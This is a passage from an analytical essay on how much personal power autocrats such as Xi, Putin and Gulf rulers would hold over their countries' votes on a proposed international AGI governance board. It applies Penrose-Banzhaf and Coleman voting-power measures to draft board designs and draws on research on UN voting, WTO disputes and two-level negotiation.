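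A vote on AGI would also concern the Central Science and Technology Commission, which the Party created in 2023 to direct science policy. Its head is Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier and Xi's former chief of staff. If the two commissions disagreed, the dispute would presumably go to the Politburo Standing Committee, the seven men at the top of the Party, or straight to Xi.

On paper, the Standing Committee is a collective principal. The Party's constitution requires collective leadership and forbids personality cults. It lets the general secretary convene the Politburo and its Standing Committee but not overrule either. The Central Committee, which had 376 full and alternate members when it took office in 2022, elects the general secretary and could elect someone else. But the committee usually meets once a year, and the Politburo calls the meeting.

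### Does Xi decide alone?

Xi has gained power over the colleagues who are supposed to share it with him. Since 2017, Politburo members have had to submit annual written reports on their work to the Central Committee and to him, although the rules make him one member among equals. In 2018, the National People's Congress voted 2,958 to 2 to abolish the two-term limit on the state presidency. At the 2022 Party congress, he filled the Politburo Standing Committee with allies.

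The purges of 2025 and 2026 reached the army's top commanders. In October 2025 the Party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a Politburo member and vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission. The other vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia, was the son of a close friend of Xi's father, and observers had long considered him Xi's closest military ally. The authorities announced an investigation of him in January 2026, and by late August he had lost his seat on the state's military commission, as CNA's *China removes ex-top general Zhang from Central Military Commission* (2026) reported. In September the Politburo expelled him from the Party. The expulsion notice accused him of disloyalty and of having "formed cliques and factions", according to The Free Press Journal's *Xi Jinping Cleanses High Command*.

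The Central Committee confirmed the decision at its plenum in late October, along with 32 other expulsions, a record. *China's Communist Party conclave on toughening discipline sees record expulsions, absences* (2026) lists a former senior diplomat, Liu Jianchao, and a former industry minister, Jin Zhuanglong, among those expelled. People in such posts would help draft the instructions for a delegate on an AGI board. Three sitting Politburo members have lost their places since 2022, the most in one term since 1980. Only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who has spent his career enforcing discipline, remain of the seven men on the military commission in 2022.

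The number of people who could formally replace Xi has also shrunk. Antena 3's *Xi Jinping a exclus din partid un număr record de lideri*, which relays BBC reporting, puts plenum attendance at 364 in July 2024 and 315 in October 2025. People's Daily's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) counted 279 at that session, made up of 162 members and 117 alternates. Purges account for many of the absences, though some absentees may have been ill. The Antena 3 article counts 51 members removed in Xi's third term, compared with 35 in his first and five in his second.

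In The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026), James Char, a Singapore-based scholar of the Chinese military, concludes that Xi will keep decisive control of the army and therefore of the Party. Tian Shichen, a former defence ministry official who heads a Chinese think tank, rejects the claim in the same article that Xi has concentrated personal power, and describes the principle at stake as the Party's absolute leadership over the army. The Party still follows its procedures, which supports Tian's view. China Military's *CPC plenum concludes, adopting resolution on persevering with full, rigorous Party self-governance* (2026) describes a meeting at which the Politburo presided, Xi reported on its work, and the Central Committee discussed his report and adopted a resolution. The Party's disciplinary campaign also extends far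 beyond possible rivals. Antena 3 reported that the Party's disciplinary body punished 680,000 people in the first nine months of 2026, some of them surely for corruption alone.

Xi's purge of so many people he promoted himself also raises doubt about whether he is in full control. The generals may have resisted him, or he may only have feared that they would. The charge that they formed factions does not settle which, because it comes from their accusers. Chong Ja Ian of Carnegie China expects the campaign to grow or shrink with Xi's sense of security, whatever the real level of corruption.

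This evidence leaves room for argument about how much Xi consults others and how safe he feels, but it gives much less reason to think that anyone can overrule him. There is no publicly known case of the Standing Committee doing so, and the men best placed to force him out are under arrest or in disgrace. China's written rules are those of a party regime, but in practice Xi's rule is now close to personalist. Ministries would still write the instructions for most votes on an AGI board because he cannot attend to everything. But he could take over any vote he cared about, including a veto, and his colleagues would be unwise to object.

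### Russia and the Gulf monarchies

Russia's constitution openly gives the president most of this control. He sets the main lines of foreign policy under Article 80 and directs it under Article 86. Article 83 lets him appoint and recall Russia's representatives to international organisations. He must consult committees of parliament first but does not need their consent. Parliament can remove him only for treason or another grave crime. Removal requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber and opinions from the two highest courts, whose judges he nominates. Amendments adopted in 2020 allow Vladimir Putin to stay in office until 2036.

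Putin also chairs a Security Council of senior officials, which could in theory act as a collective principal. On 21 February 2022 he asked its members on television whether Russia should recognise two breakaway regions of Ukraine. Sergei Naryshkin, the head of foreign intelligence, stammered until Putin told him to speak plainly, and then supported annexing the regions, although Putin had asked only about recognising them. The officials may have been franker in private, but the broadcast looked much more like a test of loyalty than a vote.

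Saudi Arabia's Basic Law of 1992 makes the king the final authority over all branches of government and lets him appoint and dismiss ministers. It also makes him prime minister, but in 2022 King Salman issued a royal order making an exception to that rule and gave the post to his son Mohammed, the crown prince. A Saudi delegate would formally answer to the king, but in practice probably to the crown prince. The royal family can intervene in a crisis, as in 1964, when senior princes and clerics deposed King Saud.

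The United Arab Emirates, which has invested heavily in AI, formally makes policy more collectively. The hereditary rulers of its seven emirates form a Supreme Council that sets general policy. Under Article 49 of the constitution, substantive decisions need five of the seven votes, and the five must include Abu Dhabi and Dubai. The ruler of either emirate could therefore block a policy towards an AGI board. However, Abu Dhabi has most of the oil, and its ruler is also the federal president. The other rulers rarely oppose him in public, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether Dubai's veto restrains him.

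### What the delegate reports back

A delegate normally works from written instructions. The mission tells its ministry what is coming up for a vote, officials at home draft a position, a senior official approves it, and the ministry sends it to the delegate. If the negotiations take an unexpected turn, the delegate asks for new instructions or more time. Someone who controls this process from the capital still depends on the delegate to describe what happened in the room.

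Boris Bondarev, a Russian diplomat for twenty years, resigned in May 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine. His last post was in arms control at Russia's mission to the UN in Geneva. In *The Sources of Russian Misconduct*, an essay for *Foreign Affairs* later that year, he describes diplomats who learned to tell officials in Moscow what they wanted to hear. Their cables exaggerated Russia's successes and left out its failures, and ambassadors competed to send the most flattering ones. Diplomats repeated Moscow's propaganda abroad and then reported home that it had worked. Bondarev thinks this helped mislead Putin about Ukraine.

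He is one witness, writing for a Western audience about a government he had just denounced, and he was not senior enough to see what reached Putin. But his account fits a 2023 *Financial Times* report that the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, learned of the invasion only hours before it began. If so, the ministry had little chance to correct the president's mistakes, whatever its cables contained.

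A delegate who fears the ruler is less likely to ignore instructions, but more likely to send misleading reports that lead the ruler to give bad ones. Suppose a safety test goes badly and the other members want to delay deployment. A delegate who expects the ruler to suspect an American trick might report one, and the ruler might then veto the delay. People also flatter presidents of democracies, but those presidents have opponents who want to expose mistakes. Congress can call officials to testify, and a free press can interview the engineers. The Chinese purges have probably made candour riskier for officials in Beijing, though no Chinese diplomat has published an account like Bondarev's.

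### Would insiders punish a vote?

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik (2012) counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders, meaning other members of the government or the security forces, overthrew 205 of them (68%). Popular uprisings removed 32, another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise, assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16. A dictator therefore has much more reason to fear insiders than crowds. On this view, no dictator has a truly personal veto, because the people who can depose him are in effect his principals.

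The count covers only rulers who fell unconstitutionally, which leaves out about a third of those who left power, including many who died in office. It is also of little use for understanding long-serving rulers, for reasons Svolik's own theory explains. A ruler and his allies start by sharing power, and the allies can threaten to rebel if he takes more than his share. But they cannot see everything he does, and a failed rebellion could cost them their lives, so they let small power grabs pass. Each successful grab makes rebellion harder, until the threat is no longer credible and the ruler has become what Svolik calls an established autocrat. Regular politburo meetings help the allies by revealing what the ruler is doing early enough for them to stop him.

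Svolik gave contemporary China as an example of regular, institutionalised changes of leader. His book came out in November 2012, the month Xi took over the Party. China is no longer a good example of this, but the theory still holds, because Xi has since followed the path to established autocracy that it describes.

Even where insiders could remove a ruler, they might not do so over foreign policy. Weeks argues in *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014) that some autocrats face punishment at home for failures abroad, while others can survive all but the worst defeats. Argentina's generals forced out Leopoldo Galtieri within days of losing the Falklands in June 1982. Saddam Hussein ruled for another twelve years after losing a far larger war in 1991.

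Nikita Khrushchev's case is the most useful for an AGI board, because he led a machine and his gamble concerned nuclear weapons. In 1962 the Soviet leadership approved his plan to put missiles in Cuba, although Anastas Mikoyan, one of its senior members, had doubts. The risk of removal did not stop Khrushchev from sending the missiles, and his colleagues did not remove him until October 1964, two years after the crisis. Cuba was among their complaints, but they were at least as angry about his handling of farming and his constant reorganisations of the Party.

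A single vote on a board would usually give insiders less reason to act than the Cuban crisis did. They would have to learn of it, understand it, care enough to risk their lives, and move before it took effect. Many of the board's decisions would mainly affect foreigners, so if a dictator vetoed a stricter safety rule, his generals might never hear of it. They would notice sooner if the country lost its good standing under MacAskill's plan because of him, since the lost trade would hurt some of their businesses. The threat of a coup thus mainly restrains votes that hurt the ruler's supporters, and does so with a delay. A Danish majority that disliked a vote could order a different one beforehand, without anyone risking prison.

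Insiders should care most about the rule against AI systems that are loyal to one person. A ruler depends on his generals and police chiefs partly because he cannot watch or fight everyone himself. If AI systems that obeyed only him could do that work, he could dismiss the people who now have some hold over him. Those people would have a strong interest in the board keeping the rule, even if they had never cared about anyone else's rights. But the ruler would instruct the delegate, and if the board met in secret, the delegate might be the only other person in the country who knew how it had voted.

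## How much power does a seat give one person?

A ruler who has sole authority to instruct his country's delegate controls all of the seat's power, but how much power the seat has depends on the board's voting rule. Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist, worked out a way to measure that power in 1946. His method also applies to the people who decide how a seat votes, so it can compare a dictator with a president who needs a legislature's consent.

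### Deciding, preventing and initiating

Suppose every member of a board tosses a fair coin and votes yes on heads and no on tails. With *n* members, the votes can fall in 2ⁿ equally likely ways. A member is decisive if it could change the result by changing its own vote, and Penrose's measure is the probability of this. The American lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented the idea in 1965, so specialists now speak of the Penrose-Banzhaf measure. If ηᵢ is the number of ways the other members can vote that leave the result up to member *i*, then

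ψᵢ = ηᵢ / 2ⁿ⁻¹

since the other members' votes can fall in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways. A member who always decides the result scores 1, and a member whose vote never matters scores 0.

A member can have a vote and still score 0 for voting power. *A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003) gives the example of Luxembourg in the European Community's Council of Ministers from 1958 to 1972. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A measure needed 12 votes to pass. Because the other five members each had an even number of votes, their votes for a measure could never add up to 11, the only total at which Luxembourg's vote would have changed the result.

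The sociologist James Coleman thought that a single number hid an important difference, and in 1971 he proposed two. A member's power to prevent action is the chance that it is decisive, given that the measure passes. Its power to initiate action is the chance that it is decisive, given that the measure fails. If ω is the number of the 2ⁿ ways of voting in which the measure passes, the formulas, as Leech (2002) sets them out in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices to Inform the Choice of Voting*, are

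power to prevent: Pᵢ = ηᵢ / ω

power to initiate: Iᵢ = ηᵢ / (2ⁿ − ω)

On a board of five equal seats, the other four members can vote yes or no in 16 combinations. Under simple majority, a member decides the result when the others split two against two, which happens in 6 of the 16. If four votes are needed, exactly three of the others must vote yes, which happens in 4. Under unanimity, all four must vote yes, which happens in only 1.

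| Yes votes needed | Chance of deciding | Power to prevent | Power to initiate | Chance that a measure passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 6/16 (0.375) | 6/16 (0.375) | 6/16 (0.375) | 16/32 (0.50) |
| 4 of 5 | 4/16 (0.25) | 4/6 (0.67) | 4/26 (0.15) | 6/32 (0.19) |
| 5 of 5 | 1/16 (0.06) | 1/1 (1.00) | 1/31 (0.03) | 1/32 (0.03) |

Unanimity gives each member a veto, so each member's power to prevent is 1. But a measure then fails in 31 of the 32 cases, and a member could have rescued it in only one of them, the case where that member alone voted no. Unanimity would therefore be much more useful to a dictator who wants to obstruct the board than to one who wants it to do something, such as release a model's weights.

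John Maynard Keynes made a similar point in 1943, when Britain and the United States were negotiating over the future IMF. As Leech recounts, the Americans expected to hold about a third of the votes and wanted major decisions to need four-fifths. Keynes replied that the four-fifths rule would limit their power to make changes as much as it increased their power to block them. He also opposed giving any country a veto unless every country had one, whatever its financial contribution. The Americans got their veto, and the IMF's most important decisions need 85% of the votes. Leech finds that at this threshold the United States has total power to block decisions, but its power to initiate them is close to zero, as is every other member's power to do either. A companion study by Leech finds that on ordinary decisions, where the United States has no veto, it has considerably more power than its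 17% of the votes would suggest.

The Penrose-Banzhaf measure seems to treat vetoes oddly. When the five-seat board moves from simple majority to unanimity, every member gains a veto, yet each member's score falls from 6/16 to 1/16. Abizadeh and Vetta (2022), in *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power*, tested the measure against five conditions that they think any sensible treatment of veto-holders should meet, and it failed four. They prefer a "Recursive Measure", which gives partial credit to members who got their way without being decisive. On a unanimous board, this means dividing the credit for a defeat equally among those who voted no. A member of the five-seat board then scores 0.6 under simple majority and 0.225 under unanimity, and about 0.19 of the 0.225 comes from voting no. Unanimity still reduces a member's overall influence on this measure, but the proportional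 drop is much smaller. For the question of dictators' vetoes, Coleman's pair of numbers is more useful than either single score, because it measures the power to block action separately from the power to initiate it.

### From the seat to the person

Coleman also studied voting bodies that sit inside larger ones, which specialists call compound voting games. The basic rule is that a person's power on the board equals his power to decide his country's vote multiplied by the country's power to decide the board's. An autocrat who decides alone has a power of 1 over his country's vote, so he has the seat's full power of 0.375 on the five-seat board under simple majority.

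At the other extreme, 150 million voters, about as many as vote in an American presidential election, could decide the seat's vote by referendum. With *N* voters, the chance that the others split evenly is about √(2/πN), which here is 0.000065, or one in 15,000. Each voter would hold that fraction of the seat's power, so the autocrat would have about 15,000 times as much power as any one voter.

No country instructs its delegates by referendum, so the cases in between matter more. If the seven men on China's Politburo Standing Committee really settled votes by majority, each would decide the Chinese vote in 20 of the 64 ways the other six could vote (0.31), and Xi would have no more power than the rest. If Xi can overrule them, he scores 1 and they score 0. The United Arab Emirates' constitution, as written, falls between the two, since only the rulers of Abu Dhabi and Dubai, out of seven,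 can each block a yes vote alone.

Divided government in a democracy can work like the Emirati rule. Suppose one of the five board members is a democracy whose delegate may vote yes only if the president and both chambers of the legislature consent, and the other four are autocracies with one ruler each. Under unanimity, seven deciders must agree: the four autocrats, the president and the two chambers. Each of the seven can block the board and is decisive in 1 of 64 cases.

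Simple multiplication would have given the autocrats 1/16, which is too high because it assumes that every other seat votes yes half the time. The democracy's seat now does so only one time in eight. The democracy's domestic checks have therefore reduced the autocrats' chance of getting anything passed, as well as the president's. Everyone's power to initiate is now 1/127, but the autocrats' and the president's veto power is unchanged.

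Requiring the legislature's consent adds two vetoes, one for each chamber, and leaves the president's in place. Using a chamber's veto takes a majority of its members, so no single person holds it. A single member of a 100-seat senate would decide its vote about 8% of the time. The president can refuse without anyone's agreement. If he alone instructs the delegate, as the American President does at the UN, the chambers have no say and his figures are the same as the dictator's: a 1/16 chance of deciding, a power to prevent of 1 and a power to initiate of 1/31.

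An autocrat can always get a yes from their country's seat. The president can do so only when both chambers approve, which happens one time in four if each chamber decides by coin toss. Either leader can always get a no, and a veto is a no vote, so the two differ only in their power to get a yes. Coleman's two measures cannot show this difference between people on the same board, because both divide each person's ηᵢ by totals that are the same for everyone and so always rank people in the same order.

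Under simple majority, the president's need for consent does make him less powerful than the autocrats. Each autocrat is still decisive in 37.5% of cases, compared with about 9% for the president. A board without vetoes would thus favour rulers who can decide their state's vote alone, which weakens the case for relying only on abolishing unanimity to deal with dictators.

All this assumes that a democracy votes no when its institutions disagree, as Germany does under its ESM act. If the law instead required the delegate to vote yes unless the president and both chambers all wanted a no, the president's power to prevent on the unanimous board would fall from 1 to 1/7, while each autocrat's would stay at 1. Equal seats would then give dictators a personal veto that the democratic leader lacks. Denmark comes closest to this among the systems described above, because its parliament can forbid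 a minister to vote no. Most democracies let the executive decide whether to vote no, so the inequality between their leaders and dictators is smaller than the objection to equal seats suggests.

### The blocking arithmetic of the draft designs

On the board that MacAskill proposed for Forethought, the United States would have 52% of the votes, so on ordinary decisions it scores 1 and every other member scores 0, as Luxembourg did in 1958. An autocracy that bought a large share would, even though its delegate would sit on the board, have no power over those decisions.

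The United States can also block major decisions alone, because they require two-thirds of the votes. An autocracy that bought all 23% of the votes for sale could not do so, even with the 10% reserved for countries in good standing. It would then have 33%, just short of a third, and would need help from at least one founder. The nine founders together hold 67%, enough to pass a major decision without anyone else, but only if all nine agree.

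The autocracy could still help the United States pass a major decision over the objections of the other eight founders, because its 23% and the American 52% make 75%, which is enough. The draft treaty allows this, though not under its main text, which also requires the support of two-thirds of the founders. Under that rule, the two countries would need five of the other eight.

The difference between the two versions is large. To keep the calculation simple, suppose that the eight smaller founders have equal shares and that the countries in good standing vote their 10% as a bloc. The chances of deciding a major vote are then:

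| | Draft treaty | Main text |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 71% | 27% |
| Autocracy with 23% | 29% | 9% |
| Each smaller founder | 2% | 10% |

Under the draft treaty, a Gulf monarch with enough money could become the second most powerful person on the board, well ahead of the leaders of Germany or Japan. Under the main text, he would have slightly less power than any of the founders. If the reserved 10% carried no votes and dropped out of the total, the autocracy's figures would be 32% under the draft treaty and zero under the main text. He has no veto in any of these versions, but the founders' clause greatly changes what he can help to pass.

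Companies cannot vote their equity, and Forethought does not specify whether the other shares are then rescaled, which is another gap in the draft treaty. If the shares were rescaled and companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 remaining votes, or 67.5%. It could then pass every major decision alone, including a change to the rule that the AI must not be loyal to one person. Under the main text, it would still need five other founders to agree.

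Control of the model's weights would be more equal. MacAskill would like to encrypt them, if technically feasible, so that unlocking them requires the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, regardless of their shares. Any four founders together could block this, but no single founder could, so six others could unlock the weights even if the United States objected.

The data centres have kill switches mainly in case the United States tries to seize the project. If any one founder's leader can use them without the others, the decision resembles raising a fire alarm, an example Leech takes from Coleman. Anyone can raise the alarm, so each person's power to initiate is 1, and nobody can reliably prevent it. The leaders of nine democracies would then each personally be able to shut the project down, while an autocrat who joined later would not. If no leader can use the switches alone, the only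 personal veto in the design would be the American President's, assuming Congress left him in control of the delegate.

The worry about dictators applies much better to the Executive Council that Scher and colleagues propose. With two members and a consensus rule, the United States and China each have a power to prevent of 1. Each is decisive half the time, and each has a power to initiate of 1/3, because three of the four combinations of votes fail and each country could make one of those three pass by changing its own vote. If Xi alone decides China's vote, he has a personal veto, and Trump has one too if he alone decides America's.

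If Congress required both its chambers to consent to every American yes vote, Xi's power to initiate would fall to 1/15, because the council would need four deciders to agree. His veto and Trump's would not change, so new limits would be harder to adopt but just as easy for either man to block. That is a poor result for a treaty whose limits need regular tightening.

The technical body's ordinary decisions stand unless one of the two states on the council objects. Either state can overturn a decision this way, and the other can do little to stop it. A ruler would be using the same right to say no as when he vetoes a council decision, but the veto keeps things as they are, while an objection here would undo something officials had already decided.

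### What the coin tosses leave out

Critics' main complaint is that these measures of voting power treat each government's vote as a coin toss. Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis argued in 1999 that researchers should resist applying them to the European Union, because the measures ignore what governments want and who gets to draft proposals. Countries with similar aims tend to vote together, so some combinations of votes are much more likely than others.

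Suppose the members of the five-seat board differ only in how strict they want a safety limit to be, and each votes for whichever option is closer to its own ideal. Under simple majority, the member in the middle is always on the winning side, because at least two others always vote the same way. The strictest and the laxest members have the same power score of 0.375 but can never outvote it. Under unanimity, a proposal to tighten the limit passes only if the member who wants it least agrees. If a dictator controls that member's vote, the board can tighten the limit only as far as he will accept.

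Whoever drafts a proposal also gains power over the other members, which the Penrose-Banzhaf measure doesn't count. In Moravcsik's account, executives gain similar power over parliament when they present it with a finished agreement. On MacAskill's board, the drafter would often be the United States or the company building the AI.

The figures for domestic politics depend even more on the assumption that votes are coin tosses. A president whose party controls both chambers will get the yes he wants far more than a quarter of the time, while one who faces two hostile chambers, as Trump will from January, may get it less often. The referendum figure depends almost entirely on the assumption. If every level of public support from 0 to 100% were equally likely, the chance that one of 150 million voters decided the result would be one in 150 million, about ten thousand times lower than with coin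 tosses.

Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover, the measure's best-known defenders, accept that countries with equal votes do not have equal influence, because diplomatic skill, economic power, and the intensity and direction of each country's preferences also affect the outcome. But they argue that nobody designs a voting rule to equalise these things. They compare equal voting power to equality before the law, which does not make people equally successful and is not meant to. *In Defence of Voting Power Analysis* (2003), their reply to Max Albert, who objected even to calling the approach a theory, describes what they measure as the part of a voter's actual power that comes solely from the rule. Their earlier paper, *Myths and meanings of voting power* (2001), had already called for a unified approach to formal and actual power.

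This is a good defence for judging a charter, because its drafters cannot know who will rule the member states in ten years or what those rulers will want. They therefore have reason to ask how much power the voting rule alone gives each seat. It is a weak basis for predicting votes, and the 29% for an autocracy on MacAskill's board is not a forecast of how often it would get its way. The criticism does not apply to a member with a veto, whose power to prevent is 1 however the others vote and whatever they want, because no measure can pass without its consent.

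Some members may also care less about policy than about what they can get for their votes. A ruler who needs supply contracts for his supporters may treat the board's decisions as a prize to share. The Shapley-Shubik index, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed in 1954, estimates each voter's share of such a prize. It gives each of five equal seats one-fifth under every rule in the table, so it cannot distinguish a majority board from a unanimous one. Coleman thought this index was wrong for most public decisions, because a law or a ban affects everyone and the winners cannot divide it up. Mascareñas-Pazos, Lorenzo-Freire and Alonso-Meijide (2025), in *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes*, take the milder view that no single index suits every case. For an AGI board, Coleman's approach fits votes on safety limits and weight releases, while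 the prize model fits a vote on who gets the development contract.

None of these measures accounts for the fact that members can leave. If a small state kept using its veto, the United States could threaten to build AGI alone, and the other members might then give way to the United States or carry on without the small state. China could make a similar threat on a two-member council, where its departure would end the agreement. A veto therefore gives a dictator the most power when the other members cannot proceed without his country, which depends more on the chips, engineers and data centres he controls than on the voting rule.

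## Do divided institutions change how a country votes and bargains?

If one ruler personally controls a country's vote, a new ruler should often change it. A democracy keeps its parliament, courts and civil service when its leader leaves office, so its votes should change less. Political scientists have tested this mainly on votes in the UN General Assembly, where nearly every state votes in public dozens of times a year.

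### After a change of leader

*Leadership Turnover and Foreign Policy Change* (Mattes, Leeds and Carroll, 2015) found that countries changed how they voted in the UN General Assembly after the leader's support base changed, especially if they were not democracies. The paper used new data on whether each incoming leader relied on different groups from the last. In Britain, for example, the support base changes when a Labour prime minister replaces a Conservative, but stays roughly the same when one Conservative replaces another.

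This is good evidence that fewer people control an autocracy's vote, but weaker evidence that only one person does. If a dictator's vote depended only on his own opinions, any successor might change it, even one with the same backers. But Mattes and colleagues advise researchers to pay less attention to changes of leader and more to changes in the groups behind them. A dictator's vote may therefore partly reflect what his generals or business allies want. The ruler's influence is hard to separate from his backers' in personalist regimes, because a new ruler usually brings his own people. The coding is also crude for party regimes. The 2012 handover from Hu Jintao to Xi presumably counts as no change of supporters because both led the same party, although Chinese foreign policy became much more assertive afterwards.

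In *Leader Turnover, Institutions, and Voting at the UN General Assembly* (2016), Alastair Smith, who helped develop the theory of winning coalitions, studied how closely countries voted with the United States. He found that a change of leader made a realignment more likely, especially where the leader depended on a small coalition. Countries tended to move towards a neutral position, so friends of the United States voted with it less and opponents voted with it more, though democracies moved less than other countries.

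A new government might change its votes because it has different convictions or because it wants something in return. Dreher and Jensen (2013), in *Country or leader?*, tried to distinguish these motives in UN General Assembly votes from 1985 to 2008. Each year the US State Department lists the votes it considers important, and American diplomats lobby hard on them. Comparing these votes with the rest can show whether a country's preferences have changed or only its external position, as Dreher and Jensen explained in a 2009 working paper of the same name. They found that governments with new rulers supported the United States more on the important votes, but found no robust shift on the others. They concluded that material gain was the most likely reason.

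Democracies can change course too. In data covering 1949 to 2019, Western countries voted with the United States 7.2 percentage points less often under Trump than under earlier presidents. The change was presumably in American votes, since the other countries did not all change governments in 2017. American law lets a President change how the country votes without asking Congress, so the example suggests that the rules for instructing the delegate may matter as much as whether the country is a democracy.

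Part of that drop may come from changes in the agenda, however. If the Assembly votes on more resolutions about Israel one year, American agreement with Europe may fall even though no government has changed its mind. Brazys and Panke, in *Why do states change positions in the United Nations General Assembly?*, avoided this problem by following resolutions that recur across years. They still found considerable change, though it varied.

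The broadest test is *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (Leeds and Mattes 2022), which covers leadership transitions from 1918 to 2018, according to Rice University's *New Rice book*. It examines military alliances, economic sanctions and trade as well as Assembly votes. When a leader with different supporters took over, democracies changed their policies on alliances, votes and sanctions less than autocracies did. Leeds and Mattes attribute this to how democracies select leaders and make policy. A candidate who needs millions of votes usually cannot stray far from what the last winner promised, and a new leader who wants to change policy often needs other people's consent.

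Trade was the exception, because democracies and autocracies were both more likely to change policy under a leader with new supporters. An older study, McGillivray and Smith's *The Impact of Leadership Turnover on Trading Relations Between States* (2004), found that trade between pairs of countries stayed fairly constant when a democracy changed leaders but fell when an autocracy did. If trade had already dropped well below its usual level, though, a new autocrat tended to restore it. The two studies' results may differ because McGillivray and Smith looked at every change of leader, while Leeds and Mattes looked for a change of supporters. Until someone reconciles the results, trade is weak evidence for either side.

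### Complaints at the World Trade Organization

A member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) that thinks another has broken the rules can file a complaint, which may end with a panel telling the offender to change its policy. Rosendorff and Smith (2017), in *Domestic Political Determinants of the Onset of WTO Disputes*, paired each member with every other member for each year from 1995 to 2008 and recorded whether the first filed a complaint against the second. Complaints are rare, occurring in 334 of 232,581 observations. Merging repeated complaints about the same issue lowers the count to 268.

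They then estimated how a change of leader in the current or previous year affected the risk of a complaint. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals for the shorter list, and a value of 1 means no effect.

| | Autocracy | Democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that the country files a complaint | 2.5 to 27 times | 0.35 to 0.69 times |
| Risk that another country files one against it | 1.1 to 8.5 times | 0.63 to 1.2 times |

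Rosendorff and Smith attribute this to which industries leaders protect and how much. An autocrat heavily protects a few industries, and his successor may favour entirely different ones, which angers new trading partners and gives the government new grievances. A democratic leader protects many industries a little, and his successor protects mostly the same ones.

The direction is plausible, but a range from 2.5 to 27 leaves the size of the effect very uncertain. Autocracies file few complaints, and the most democratic members are between 6.5 and 50 times as likely to file as the most autocratic. The simple counts, which mix all types of regime, also support the effect less consistently than the model does. Among pairs of countries with no recent dispute, the rate of complaints rises from 6.9 per 10,000 when neither leader has changed to 11.8 when both have, but the second figure is based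 on only 16 complaints. Among pairs that had a dispute in the previous two years, the rate is lower when both leaders have changed (47 per 10,000 compared with 67).

### Are the most personal regimes the least steady?

Li and Zha (2024), in *Leadership turnover, winning coalition size and foreign policy realignment*, studied 154 countries' policies towards China from 1972 to 2015. They found that policies changed most after a new leader took over when the winning coalition, the group a ruler depends on to stay in power, was of middling size rather than at its smallest. This fitted the pattern they expected, in which coalitions do least to stabilise policy when they are small to middling in size. They reasoned from the theory of winning coalitions, which holds that members of a growing coalition at first become worse off, because they share private rewards among more people, and only later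 gain from better public services.

If this finding is right, an absolute monarchy might change its votes less after a succession than a shaky electoral autocracy would. The finding covers only policy towards one major power, and coalition size is hard to measure. Still, it is a reason not to judge how personal a regime is by how much its votes change, since a king and his son may each rule alone and want the same things.

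In *International Constraints, Political Turnover, and Voting Consistency*, Matthew DiLorenzo of Old Dominion University and Bryan Rooney found that a change of leader affected Assembly votes across a wide range of international conditions. They tested whether outside pressure outweighs a change of leadership, as it might for a small state that depends on a powerful neighbour. They examined three kinds of pressure: the security environment, socialisation (the pull of other states' norms) and economic dependence.

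### From the Assembly to a board with real power

Most UN General Assembly resolutions are not binding, and one country's vote rarely decides the result, so a leader can vote to please supporters or a foreign patron with almost no consequences. A vote on an AGI board could delay a deployment or cut a country off from trade in AI. These higher stakes could make new leaders either more careful or more eager to change policy, and the Assembly results do not show which. The evidence on alliances and sanctions is more relevant, because those policies have real consequences. In that evidence, as in the votes, democracies change policy less than autocracies when a new leader relies on different supporters.

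The finding about important votes probably applies best to an AGI board. If Washington can win votes in a body with little power by offering material rewards, it and other rich members would surely try harder on a board that controlled AGI. The UN Security Council, whose resolutions can bind members, gives some idea of how much they might offer. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker's *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006) estimates that American aid to a developing country rises by 59% while it holds a two-year seat. Where one ruler decides the vote, a buyer has to satisfy only that ruler. In a democracy whose parliament must approve a yes vote, the buyer may have to offer something that a majority of legislators will defend in public, though it may still be able to get a no vote for less.

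### Does a difficult parliament help at the table?

A country's institutions also affect what it can get in negotiations before a vote. Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) describes negotiation as a game at two tables. At the international table, the negotiator bargains with other governments. At the domestic table, the negotiator deals with legislators and others who must approve the result. The agreements they would accept make up the country's win-set. Two countries can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap. A large win-set makes an overlap more likely, but the other side can push for more if it knows the win-set is large.

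Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that having little room to concede can help a negotiator. If a negotiator plainly cannot concede, the other side must concede or get nothing. Schelling's example was an American government whose position Congress had fixed by law, when everyone knew Congress would not meet in time to change it. Political scientists call the general claim the Schelling conjecture.

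Suppose a democracy and a monarchy share a finished AI model that neither may deploy without the other's consent, and they are negotiating how many months of safety testing must come first. The monarch wants to deploy quickly but would wait up to 18 months rather than lose the deal. The democracy's president would accept any period of at least 6 months. Both would therefore accept anything from 6 to 18 months, and if they split the difference they settle on 12. If the president also needs the consent of a legislature that insists on at least 12 months, the range shrinks to between 12 and 18, and the midpoint rises to 15.

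| Legislature's minimum | Monarch's maximum | What both sides accept | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| No legislature | 18 months | 6 to 18 months | 12 months |
| 4 months | 18 months | 6 to 18 months | 12 months |
| 12 months | 18 months | 12 to 18 months | 15 months |
| 20 months | 18 months | Nothing | No deal |
| No legislature | 10 months | 6 to 10 months | 8 months |
| 12 months | 10 months | Nothing | No deal |

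The legislature makes no difference if it is easier to please than the president, and it prevents a deal if it demands too much. Helen Milner and Peter Rosendorff reached a similar conclusion with a formal model in 1997: a legislature helps its negotiator only when its demands are somewhat, but not much, tougher than his. In the last two rows, the monarch is constrained, perhaps by relatives who will not wait more than ten months. He gets a shorter test if the president can decide alone, but there is no deal if both men are constrained.

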